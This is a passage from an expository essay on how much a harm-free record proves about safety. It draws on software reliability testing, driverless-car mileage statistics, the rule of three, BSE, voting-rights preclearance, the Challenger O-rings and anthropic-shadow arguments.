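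Redundancy could reduce the testing needed to show that software rarely fails, but only if the redundant versions fail independently. Three teams could write the same program separately, and the aircraft could follow whichever answer at least two versions give. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours, and calculating it requires only enough testing to measure each version's failure rate. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the true rate could be as high as 1% an hour.

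Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams make mistakes in the same places. Confirming that versions are independent enough for a one-in-a-billion claim would take as much testing as confirming the claim itself.

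Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit the problem after twenty years and stress that they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Fast computers can now simulate enormous amounts of use, but this shifts the doubt to the test equipment, particularly to whether the part that checks the program's answers is correct. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail less than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than that for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B.

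Regulators have taken different approaches to software standards that nobody can test. When Littlewood and Strigini first wrote, aviation guidance dropped the numerical standard for software and asked for good engineering practice instead, which they thought fell far short of the assurance needed. Draft guidance for British nuclear plants told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants relied on separate safety systems for any further reduction in risk. The nuclear approach seems better, because a company can test a one-in-10,000 claim with about 30,000 demands without a failure.

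### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

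Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A fleet of 2,500 cars would cover the necessary distance in about six months. But a company with 2,500 driverless cars on public roads has in effect released them, so someone must have relaxed the restriction before the evidence existed, and how fast to expand the fleet is a separate decision.

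A rule that requires 275 million miles without a death would also reject many cars that are safer than the average human driver. A car only as safe as that driver would pass 5% of the time, as intended. A car twice as safe would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, so it would pass only 22% of the time. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four.

Tests that allow for some deaths require much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if driverless cars are 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of detecting this at 95% confidence would need 11 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars about 500 years. They also warn that the death rate for human drivers changes. The American rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but was 1.20 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, about 250 million miles without a death would be enough to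 show at 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe as people, even if the cars themselves had not improved.

Companies can collect evidence about more common harms much faster. A driverless car needs 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash to show that it matches the rate of reported crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (55 fewer). The last two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 of these more serious crashes, compared with three for Waymo's cars.

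Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps of that size, though the choice of benchmark could explain part of them. The figures make it more likely that the cars also kill fewer people, but they do not prove it, because fatal crashes may have different causes from crashes that only injure people.

### Giving credit for what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers knew before the cars went on the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) include this knowledge in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that they are no worse than human drivers.

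Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior that gives a probability for every possible death rate. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, so statisticians usually fill the gaps with a convenient curve. When the data contain no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the part of the prior that they can defend, such as the 90% above. Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that would leave the assessor least confident after seeing the record.

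For a clean record, that worst prior assigns 90% probability to cars exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, the least safe cars that still meet the goal. It assigns the other 10% to cars barely more dangerous than human drivers, because those are the hardest unacceptable cars to detect.

Imagine 100 car designs, 90 good and 10 bad in this sense, that each drive 69 million miles. A good design has a 99% chance of causing no deaths, and a bad one has a 47% chance. On average, 89.3 good designs and 4.7 bad ones finish with clean records, so 95% of the designs with clean records are good. About half of the bad designs cause at least one death and are exposed. A clean record therefore raises the assessor's confidence that a design is good only from the prior of 90% to 95%.

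In general, with prior confidence θ, a human death rate *p* and a goal ε, the distance needed for 95% confidence is:

*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

The 19 appears because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues report the results for 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the other rows.

| Prior confidence that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers |
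|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row is correct because someone who is already 95% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than people needs no driving data to be 95% sure that they are at least as safe. A regulator who accepts 69 million miles as enough is therefore relying mainly on the company's reasons for the initial 90% confidence.

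Zhao and colleagues suggest that those reasons could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. If the backup system does not depend on machine learning, engineers can check it by conventional methods. The suggestion is sensible, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify priors strong enough for the levels of safety people want from driverless cars.

The conservative method requires many more miles after a death. Suppose a company wants to show, with one death in its record, that its cars kill people at a little over a third of the human rate. It needs 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior, but 3.9 billion with the conservative method and the same 90% confidence as before. The worst prior now puts the 90% on the cars being nearly perfect, and a death is strong evidence against that.

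Even when no failures have been observed, the method often requires more testing than a convenient prior does. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, apply it to software that acts only when called on, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. An observer with a flat prior over the chance of failure needs 4,602 successful demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad then divide the same prior into three ranges, keep only the total probability of each, and assume the worst case within them. The requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they divide the ranges. The lower requirement therefore depended heavily on details of the flat prior for which nobody had given any evidence.

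### Mistaking the bound for an estimate

The rule of three gives the highest risk that remains plausible after a clean record, which may be far above the most likely risk. Drug labels can overstate a risk by treating this upper limit as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale, regulatory guidance tells companies to derive its frequency from 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients in the trials, rather than from the number of reports. If the trials had 1,500 patients, the company would list the side effect in the frequency category that includes one patient in 500, even if it affects only one in a million.

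Winkler and colleagues argue that the bound can even be incautious, because a high estimate of a test's false-positive rate makes a positive result look less likely to mean illness. The newborn daughter of one of them, James Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of being ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, and it had given no false positives so far. The rule of three puts the upper bound on that rate at 3 in 13,000. Since the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, a rate that high gives her about a 2% chance of being ill. When Smith and his colleagues combined the record with expert opinion about the test, they put the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000 and her chance of illness at about 5%.

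An exaggerated figure for a new product's risk also makes a restriction look safer than it is if the restriction keeps an older and more dangerous product in use.

Winkler and colleagues would replace the bound with a full prior based on what experts know. For the contrast agent, they assume before the study that the expected risk is 0.15%, the same as for the old agent, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk falls to 0.022% and the upper bound falls to 0.11%, compared with an upper bound of 1.8% under the rule of three.

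That is a lot to conclude from a record that the old agent would have matched 78% of the time. The conclusion is so strong because of the curve that Winkler and colleagues fitted to their two assumptions. The curve implies about a two-in-three chance, before any patient has received the new agent, that it harms fewer than one patient in a million. A radiologist could accept both assumptions and still be surprised by this. Priors meant to express ignorance are no safer, since the common ones give upper bounds on the risk of harm for these 167 patients that range from almost zero to 1.8%. Assessors should state their priors openly, as Winkler and colleagues argue, and should also check what else those priors imply.

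In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson offer a simpler alternative. They call 3/*n* a worst case and propose 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate, which approximates a method that minimises the largest expected error. In one of their examples, a hospital had two serious incidents in about 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a risk of 0.4%. After it had a radiologist check the position of every tube, the next 125 insertions went without incident. The rule of three gives a risk of up to 2.4%, while the new formula gives 0.32%. Quigley and colleagues conclude that the check reduced the risk.

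This conclusion does not follow, because at the old risk of 0.4%, a run of 125 safe insertions would happen about 61% of the time. The formula gives a figure below 0.4% after any run of more than 100 safe insertions, even if the radiologist never looks at the X-rays. That figure may still be useful as a rough estimate for planning, but it cannot show that one procedure is safer than another.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne answers Winkler and colleagues by defending a rule that people can remember and use without a computer. Browne suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7), which is more accurate than 3/*n* for small samples. After ten trials without harm, it gives 26%, close to the exact bound, while 3/*n* gives 30%. A decision-maker can use this bound to check whether a record meets a stated standard, but needs an estimate, with its prior stated,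 to compare the expected harm of lifting a restriction with that of keeping it.

### When the count overstates the exposure

All of these formulas assume that *n* measures the relevant exposure. Even if no harm is delayed or goes unreported, *n* may be much larger than that exposure.

Suppose 100 hospitals each treat 100 patients. If the harm depends on each patient's own body, there have been 10,000 independent trials, and the bound is 0.03%. If it depends on something that everyone at a hospital shares, such as a contaminated batch, there have been only 100 trials, and up to 3% of hospitals could have the problem. Software can be an extreme case. A program that starts from the same state gives the same answer to the same input, so a million repetitions of one test count as a single trial. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can significantly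 change a conservative assessment.

The formulas also assume that the system stays the same, but companies usually change a product while testing it. Driverless cars receive new software throughout their trials, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only another long run without failures can rule this out. Zhao and colleagues think it may be reasonable to pool the miles driven before and after an update if a separate safety system stays unchanged and largely determines how often the cars crash.

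A trend in past data is a poor substitute for a new count. Zhao and colleagues also studied 51 months of data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's test cars. They estimated that the typical distance to the next takeover was 7,000 to 8,000 miles, which is useful for planning tests. But a model of past improvement can't show that the latest update was safe, because a bad update doesn't affect the data until something goes wrong.

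After a failure in testing, developers may want to fix the fault and start again with a clean record. Salako and Muhammad describe a stricter rule from Littlewood and Wright, under which the failure stays in the record and assessors assume that the repair changed nothing. With a flat prior, the requirement for the reactor software then rises from 4,602 demands to 9,229. If an update gives a system new abilities, the earlier record is also harder to rely on, because the old version may have been unable to cause the harm at all.

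Test conditions must also match the conditions of use, and in the same proportions. Suppose that 1% of all driving takes place at night in snow. A fleet that covers 275 million representative miles has driven 2.75 million of them in those conditions. With no deaths, the bound for snowy nights is 109 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundred times the average human rate. If the company did not drive its cars in snow, it could still advertise 275 million miles without a death, but the record would give no bound for snowy nights.

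The human death rate used for comparison also needs to be chosen carefully. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all American traffic, including motorcycles, which have about 23. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and increase the distance driverless cars have to cover. A company that wants approval only for city streets in dry weather should be judged on miles driven in those conditions, against the human death rate on the same streets in the same weather.

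## Checking for other reasons why no harm was seen

Applying the rule of three means treating every patient or mile without a reported harm as one without harm, which is a mistake if the harm takes years to appear or nobody reports it. Even an accurate count can mislead if the restriction prevented the harm or the users were lucky. Some feared catastrophes would leave nobody alive to record them. Each possibility raises *s*, the chance that a dangerous technology would have produced no observed harm, so a decision-maker should look into them before relying on a clean record.

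### Harm that is hidden or still developing

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. Cattle were catching it from feed that contained the remains of other cattle, and the government banned such feed in July 1988. It was less clear whether people could catch the disease from beef. A related disease, scrapie, had infected British sheep for more than two centuries with no sign of harm to the people who ate them. In February 1989, a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reasoned that BSE would probably behave the same way, and called the risk to people remote.

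Southwood's group added that the consequences would be extremely serious if its conclusion was wrong. It also warned that diseases of this kind develop so slowly in people that complete reassurance might take a decade or more. Ministers and officials repeated the conclusion much more often than the warnings. In May 1990, after a cat died of a similar disease, the government's chief medical officer said that everyone could safely eat British beef. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. As late as December 1995, the prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that there was no scientific evidence that people could catch BSE.

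On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that doctors had found ten people with a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease. A nineteen-year-old had already died of the new form. The most likely cause was exposure to BSE before late 1989, when the government banned the riskiest offal from human food. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

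The Phillips Inquiry, a public inquiry, reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied, because ministers believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. For years, officials had cited Southwood's provisional opinion as if it were a scientific certainty.

The absence of human cases in 1990 was almost no evidence that BSE was harmless to people, because they had been eating beef from infected cattle for only a few years. Kuru, a related disease that people in Papua New Guinea caught by eating dead relatives, can take more than forty years to appear. The record for scrapie was long enough, but scrapie is a different disease. The dead cat mattered because cats were not known to catch scrapie. BSE could evidently infect species that scrapie did not, which weakened the main argument for thinking people were safe.

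Latency can hide much of a product's harm. Suppose a product gains a million users at a steady rate over 12 years and will eventually make one in 1,000 of them ill. The illness appears between 10 and 30 years after a person starts using the product, with every delay in that range equally likely. At the end of the twelfth year, 1,000 people are ill or will become ill.

Only people who joined in the first two years can have fallen ill so far. They make up a sixth of all users, so they include about 167 of the 1,000 victims. On average they joined eleven years ago, which puts them one year into the twenty-year period in which the illness appears, so about one in twenty of the 167, or roughly eight people, are already ill. If doctors report one case in ten, the expected number of reports is 0.83, and the chance of no reports is e^(−0.83), or about 43%.

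| Years since launch | Cases that have appeared | Chance of no reports if doctors report one case in ten | Chance of no reports if doctors report every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 2 | 81% | 12% |
| 12 | 8 | 43% | 0.02% |
| 13 | 19 | 15% | Practically none |
| 15 | 52 | 0.5% | Practically none |

Applying the rule of three to a million users with no reported illness gives an upper bound on the risk of 3 in a million, but the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The correct exposure is the number of users multiplied by the share of the harm that would have appeared by now and by the share of that harm that someone would have reported. Here that is about 833 users, which gives a bound of roughly 1 in 280.

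Recruiting more users after year 12 would not change any row of the table, because none of them could fall ill before year 22. Either waiting three more years or improving reporting would help a great deal, but waiting is the worse choice if people keep using the product in the meantime. Even at year 12, about 992 of the people the product will make ill have not yet fallen ill, and withdrawing it then may be too late to help them.

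A reporting rate of one case in ten is about normal for medicines. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of how often drug side effects are reported to the authorities, and in the median study 94% were not.

A decision-maker can estimate under-reporting even when the feared harm has never appeared, by checking how well the same monitoring system detects a harm that is known to occur. Suppose hospitals report 40 cases of a known side effect, and a separate survey of patients finds 50, of which 10 are also on the hospitals' list. The hospitals reported a fifth of the survey's cases. If the two lists are independent, the hospitals probably reported about a fifth of all cases, which implies a total of about 200. Severe cases are probably more likely to appear on both lists, which would make this estimate too low.

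A harm may also go unnoticed because it doesn't stand out from the background. In 1990, the British government set up a unit to watch for changes in CJD. The unit noticed the new disease partly because the victims were mostly in their teens, twenties and thirties, while ordinary CJD usually strikes people in their sixties. Ten extra cases among elderly patients with typical symptoms could easily have escaped notice, since Britain already had dozens of cases of ordinary CJD a year.

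For a harm with a long latency, the best test is often to look for an earlier sign of it, but this needs a comparison group just as a study of the harm itself would. Gill and colleagues (2013) examined 32,441 appendices that British surgeons had removed, and found the abnormal protein associated with variant CJD in 16 of them. That suggested that about one person in 2,000 carried the protein, far more than would be expected from the number of deaths. But a later survey also found it in a few appendices removed before the BSE epidemic is thought to have begun, and in a few from people born after the main controls took effect. It is therefore unclear how many of the 16 cases were related to BSE.

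### Harm that the restriction prevented

A well-known dispute about whether a restriction explains the absence of harm concerns American election law. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a history of racial discrimination to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing their voting rules. By 2013, Black and white people had been registering and voting at roughly equal rates in much of the South for decades. Shelby County, Alabama, argued that preclearance had become an unjustified burden.

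In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that conditions had changed dramatically, and that Congress could not keep choosing which places to supervise with a formula based on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, compared the decision to "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". She also argued that any law of this kind is hard to renew, because opponents call it unnecessary if it works and leaves little discrimination to point to, and there is little reason to renew it if it fails and discrimination remains common.

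Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, answered that if supporters may always attribute good behaviour to deterrence, no record could ever be clean enough to end the supervision.

Both arguments are sound but incomplete. If the restriction would have prevented the harm anyway, *s* is 100% and the clean record does not change the prior. But a supporter who stops there has made the restriction permanent, much as Earl Warren did when he treated the absence of sabotage as ominous. The way to avoid this is to find evidence that would look different if the danger had passed.

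One way to check whether a restriction is preventing harm is to count what it has stopped, as Ginsburg did for preclearance. Between 1982 and 2006, federal officials blocked more than 700 voting changes as discriminatory, and local governments altered or withdrew over 800 more. In 2001, for example, the mayor and all-white board of Kilmichael, Mississippi, cancelled the town's election after an unprecedented number of Black candidates came forward. The Justice Department required an election, and the town elected its first Black mayor.

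Blocked attempts are strong evidence that a restriction still has an effect, but a lack of them is harder to interpret. Komisarchik and White (2025), in *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, cite a count of only 76 federal objections to proposed voting changes between 2000 and 2012, five of which directly concerned voter registration. The count may be low because officials lost interest in discriminating, or because they learned which proposals would fail.

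Comparing places with and without the restriction can help separate these explanations. Congress made this comparison in 2005 and 2006, using a study of successful lawsuits under another section of the Act, which bans discriminatory voting rules nationwide. Places that needed preclearance had less than a quarter of the country's population but 56% of the successful suits, nearly four times as many per person as other places. This is good evidence because the same legal test applied everywhere and preclearance should have reduced the number of suits in the places it covered, but it is weaker evidence about any single place. One lower-court judge who opposed the existing formula thought that a narrower one, covering Alabama and a few other states with bad records, might be defensible.

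A plain comparison of restricted and unrestricted places can also mislead in either direction. Governments usually impose restrictions where the danger is greatest, so harm may be just as common there as elsewhere even if the restriction prevents a great deal of it. Researchers therefore prefer to compare how the two groups change over time, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose a restriction ends in some counties, and the gap between white and Black turnout then grows by three percentage points there and by two points in the rest of the country. Ending the restriction accounts for one point of that growth, provided the gap would otherwise have grown equally in both groups.

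Komisarchik and White compared the formerly covered counties with the rest of the country before and after the Shelby decision. Preclearance had clearly been holding back some laws. Within a day of the ruling, Texas announced that its suspended voter identification law would take effect, and other states soon tightened their rules. But the gaps in registration and turnout between white voters and Black or Hispanic voters hardly changed in those counties relative to elsewhere through the 2020 election. In some of the affected states, the raw gaps between Black and white turnout looked considerably larger in 2020 than in 2012, which shows why the comparison with other places matters.

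This suggests that preclearance was preventing less harm than Ginsburg thought, at least on this measure and in those years, but it does not quite settle the argument. Economists who used finer-grained data have found that Black and Hispanic turnout fell relative to white turnout. Another restriction also remained in force, and in 2016 a court used it to strike down a North Carolina law that had targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision". Turnout also does not capture every harm that preclearance was meant to prevent, because a law can burden people who still vote.

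The same kinds of evidence are available for a technology. If some countries never restricted it, or lifted the restriction earlier, researchers can compare how the harm changed in each, as long as the countries measured it the same way. They need to check that the trends were similar before the policies differed and that the effects did not cross borders, as pollution or a copied computer program would. If every country has kept the restriction, the regulator can count the applications it refused and ask how many would have caused harm. If the possible harm is small enough, it can also exempt a small group chosen at random and monitor it. Each side should say beforehand which result would change its mind.

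### Luck, and near misses that looked like success

The American space shuttle's two rocket boosters were built in sections, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. Each joint had one ring and a backup, and neither was supposed to burn at all. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring, and they found similar damage after several later flights. In January 1985, after the coldest launch until then, they saw that gas had blown past the first ring and reached the backup, though that shuttle, like the earlier ones, had landed safely.

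On 28 January 1986 NASA launched Challenger in still colder weather. Gas burned through a joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, complained in his own appendix to its report that officials had treated the earlier damage as evidence of safety because nothing had come of it. On one flight the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring would fail only if cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry without damage. The bridge has not collapsed, but it has no safety factor, since its designers did not expect cracks and do not know what controls their depth.

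*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, gives a less damning account of the people involved. Engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. After finding a damaged ring, they investigated it, tested further and formally classed the damage as an acceptable risk. The next damaged ring looked familiar, and slightly worse damage looked like a small departure from what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. If Vaughan is right, telling people to be more careful will not prevent it, because they thought they were being careful. Fixing a limit before the first use would help more, provided nobody could relax it merely because earlier breaches had caused no harm.

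The evidence against a cold launch was also stronger than it looked at the time. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a delay. The discussion of temperature centred on flights with damaged rings, and some of those had been warm. The commission later added the flights without damage to the comparison. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the twenty with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer.

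All 24 flights had come back, which is consistent at 95% confidence with a risk of loss as high as one in nine. NASA managers had told Feynman the risk was one in 100,000, while the engineers he asked tended to say about one in 100. The four cold flights were the relevant record for a cold launch, and four successes are consistent, at the same confidence level, with a risk as high as 53%.

NASA's staff were not unusual in taking comfort from such flights. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them.

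In one of their studies, business students, NASA staff and space contractors judged a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft could still send data because the sun happened to be in the right place. A third group read that the sun was in the wrong place and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager's decisions about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission.

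In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley put participants in charge of a simulated Mars rover, which they could drive on or stop until conditions improved. All of them learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and that driving through one carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure, but only half learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of that half chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

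Past survival can be a good reason to lower an estimate of risk. If the 40% were uncertain, three storms without damage would be evidence for a lower figure, since a 40% risk per storm would produce that result only 22% of the time. The result is troubling because both groups still gave the risk as 40% when asked, so the rover's history had made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it. The experiment does not show how often this happens among regulators, who have months to decide and colleagues to argue with, though the history of the O-rings is a reason for concern.

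How people think of a near miss seems to affect what they do next. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. People who thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

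A decision-maker can start testing for luck with the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the risk, but near misses add information that the bound leaves out. Suppose two machines have each run for 10,000 hours without hurting anyone. The upper bound for both is one injury in 3,333 hours, even though one machine has had ten near misses and the other has had none.

Suppose that engineers have good reason to think that one near miss in ten ends in an injury, and that injuries happen only in this way. The machine with ten near misses then causes about one injury in 10,000 hours. For the other machine, the rule of three puts near misses at no more than one in 3,333 hours, and therefore injuries at no more than one in 33,330. That is a much more reassuring record, although the count of injuries is the same. (Airlines can use engine shutdowns in flight in a similar way, since they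 are much more common than crashes.)

This calculation depends heavily on the one-in-ten figure, so someone has to find out what stopped each near miss from becoming an injury. If a guard designed and tested for the purpose prevented the injury, that is some evidence that the machine is safe, but it isn't if a worker just happened to be standing a metre to the left. The regulator also has to make sure that staff report near misses honestly, because operators will soon stop reporting them if they lose their licences for doing so.

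### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to find it in the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes history look safer than it was. The effect is strongest for the most destructive events and for recent ones, which would have left the least time for observers to recover or evolve again. The paper applies the argument to asteroid impacts, giant volcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars.

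Their basic model has two quantities. *P* is the probability that a catastrophe happened during some period, and *Q* is the probability that there are observers afterwards if it did. Among worlds that have observers now, the share with the catastrophe in their past is:

*PQ* / (*PQ* + 1 − *P*)

Imagine 100 planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant impact. Suppose 50 are hit, and observers exist today on only five of those but on all 50 of the others. Observers who studied their own planet's rocks would find an impact only 9% of the time, although half of all the planets were hit. As the share of hit planets with observers approaches zero, so does the share of observers who would find an impact, whatever the chance of being hit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should not infer a low risk from the lack of such catastrophes in their own past.

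If so, a harm-free record could never count in favour of a technology that might kill everyone, because survivors would see such a record however dangerous the technology was.

Several critics think this conclusion is mistaken. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record does not suffer from this kind of bias, even though some catastrophes would leave nobody to observe them afterwards. Survivors know both what the record contains and that they survived, and survival is more likely if the risk is low.

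Russian roulette illustrates the objection. Suppose that a revolver is equally likely to be empty or to have one bullet in its six chambers. A player spins the cylinder before each of ten trigger pulls and survives. If the gun were loaded, this would happen only 16% of the time, so the probability that it is loaded falls from 50% to 14%. A player who reasoned from the anthropic shadow would say that the probability is still 50%, because every player who is alive to observe the result has seen ten clicks. Very few people would accept that reasoning when deciding whether to pull the trigger an eleventh time.

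The algebra gives the same answer. Suppose that a world goes through *n* periods and suffers *k* catastrophes. Apart from a factor for the order in which they occur, the chance that this happens and that observers survive is:

(*PQ*)ᵏ (1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

To estimate *P*, an observer compares this quantity for different values of *P*. If *Q* is the same for all of them, *Q*ᵏ cancels out, and the estimate is the same as if nobody's life had been at stake. The shadow returns only if the observer treats survival as given, dividing by the overall chance of surviving, (1 − *P* + *PQ*)ⁿ.

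Christopher King (2023) objects in *Anthropically Blind* that reasoning from the anthropic shadow is also inconsistent over time. Before the game, a sensible player would plan to treat ten clicks as evidence that the gun is empty. A player who believed in the shadow would drop that plan after surviving, despite having learned nothing unexpected.

The model is still correct that people who estimate a risk by counting past catastrophes on their own planet will tend to underestimate it, on average across the planets where people survive to do the counting. The critics argue that a proper calculation already gives survival its due weight as evidence, so it needs no further correction. But if experts already knew that humanity had survived when they chose their prior, they have used that fact once and should take survival for granted rather than count it again.

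For events in the distant past, the question is harder because no one was alive beforehand to make a forecast and then check it. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Researchers can often avoid the problem by using records that do not depend on human survival, such as craters on the Moon, which show how often large objects have passed through this part of the solar system.

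Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) similarly used the Earth's age to respond to fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. If natural events often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later ones would be less likely to survive long enough, but the Earth formed fairly late. They calculated with 99.9% confidence that such events strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. Since cosmic rays already produce collisions like those in an accelerator, the machine was unlikely to add much to the danger.

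Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded that the chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year, because at any higher risk, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving its 200,000 years. They tested whether selection effects could undermine the result and found this unlikely. They noted, however, that the bound doesn't cover dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear war.

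As with the revolver, people were alive before most new technologies were introduced and could have written down how dangerous they thought each one was, so their survival since then is ordinary evidence, with the ordinary limits. Two hostile states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war between such states are consistent, by the rule of three, with a risk of up to about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through another century without one would be only 2%. Close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 leave witnesses and documents, so historians can study them like any other near miss and ask how much of the escape was luck.

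## Checking whether the record applies to a more capable version

Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war between hostile states are evidence about the next decade only if that decade's weapons, leaders and warning systems resemble the old ones. Every prediction from a past record assumes that some things stay the same, and usually the assumption is so safe that nobody states it. A bridge that carried lorries yesterday will carry them today because steel hardly changes overnight. But a company that asks a regulator to lift a restriction often wants to sell a new model, and its record of no harm comes from an old one.

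### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Engineers can calculate how much extra testing a driverless car needs if that theory is in doubt. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, to a company that has tested one version of its car and wants to release another. The same mathematics applies if the company has tested its cars in one city and wants to use them in a second. As before, the assessor starts 90% confident that the old version is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. How far the new version must drive for the same confidence depends on how sure the assessor is that it is at least as safe as the old one.

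An assessor who is certain of this can add the two versions' miles together, so the new version needs no testing. An assessor who is 99% sure needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, the formula gives 177 million miles (Zhao and colleagues report around 170 million), far more than the 69 million the old version needed when it had no record.

The method's worst-case assumption explains this. At 80%, it is like imagining 100 pairs of old and new versions. In 70 pairs, both versions are 100 times safer than human drivers. In 10, both are slightly more dangerous than human drivers. In the other 20, the old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly more dangerous than human drivers.

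If every old version drives 69 million miles, about half of the 10 unsafe ones cause a death, and their pairs drop out. All 20 pairs in which only the new version is unsafe remain. The assessor's confidence that the new version is safe enough therefore rises only from 70% to 74%. More driving by the old version could raise it to at most 78%, or 70 pairs out of 90.

The table gives the results of the formula for longer and shorter records.

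| Miles without a death by the old version | Miles the new version needs if the assessor is 99% sure it is no worse | Miles it needs if the assessor is 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 19 million | 177 million |
| 350 million | None | 161 million |
| 10 billion | None | 258 million |
| 100 billion | 867 million | 1.2 billion |

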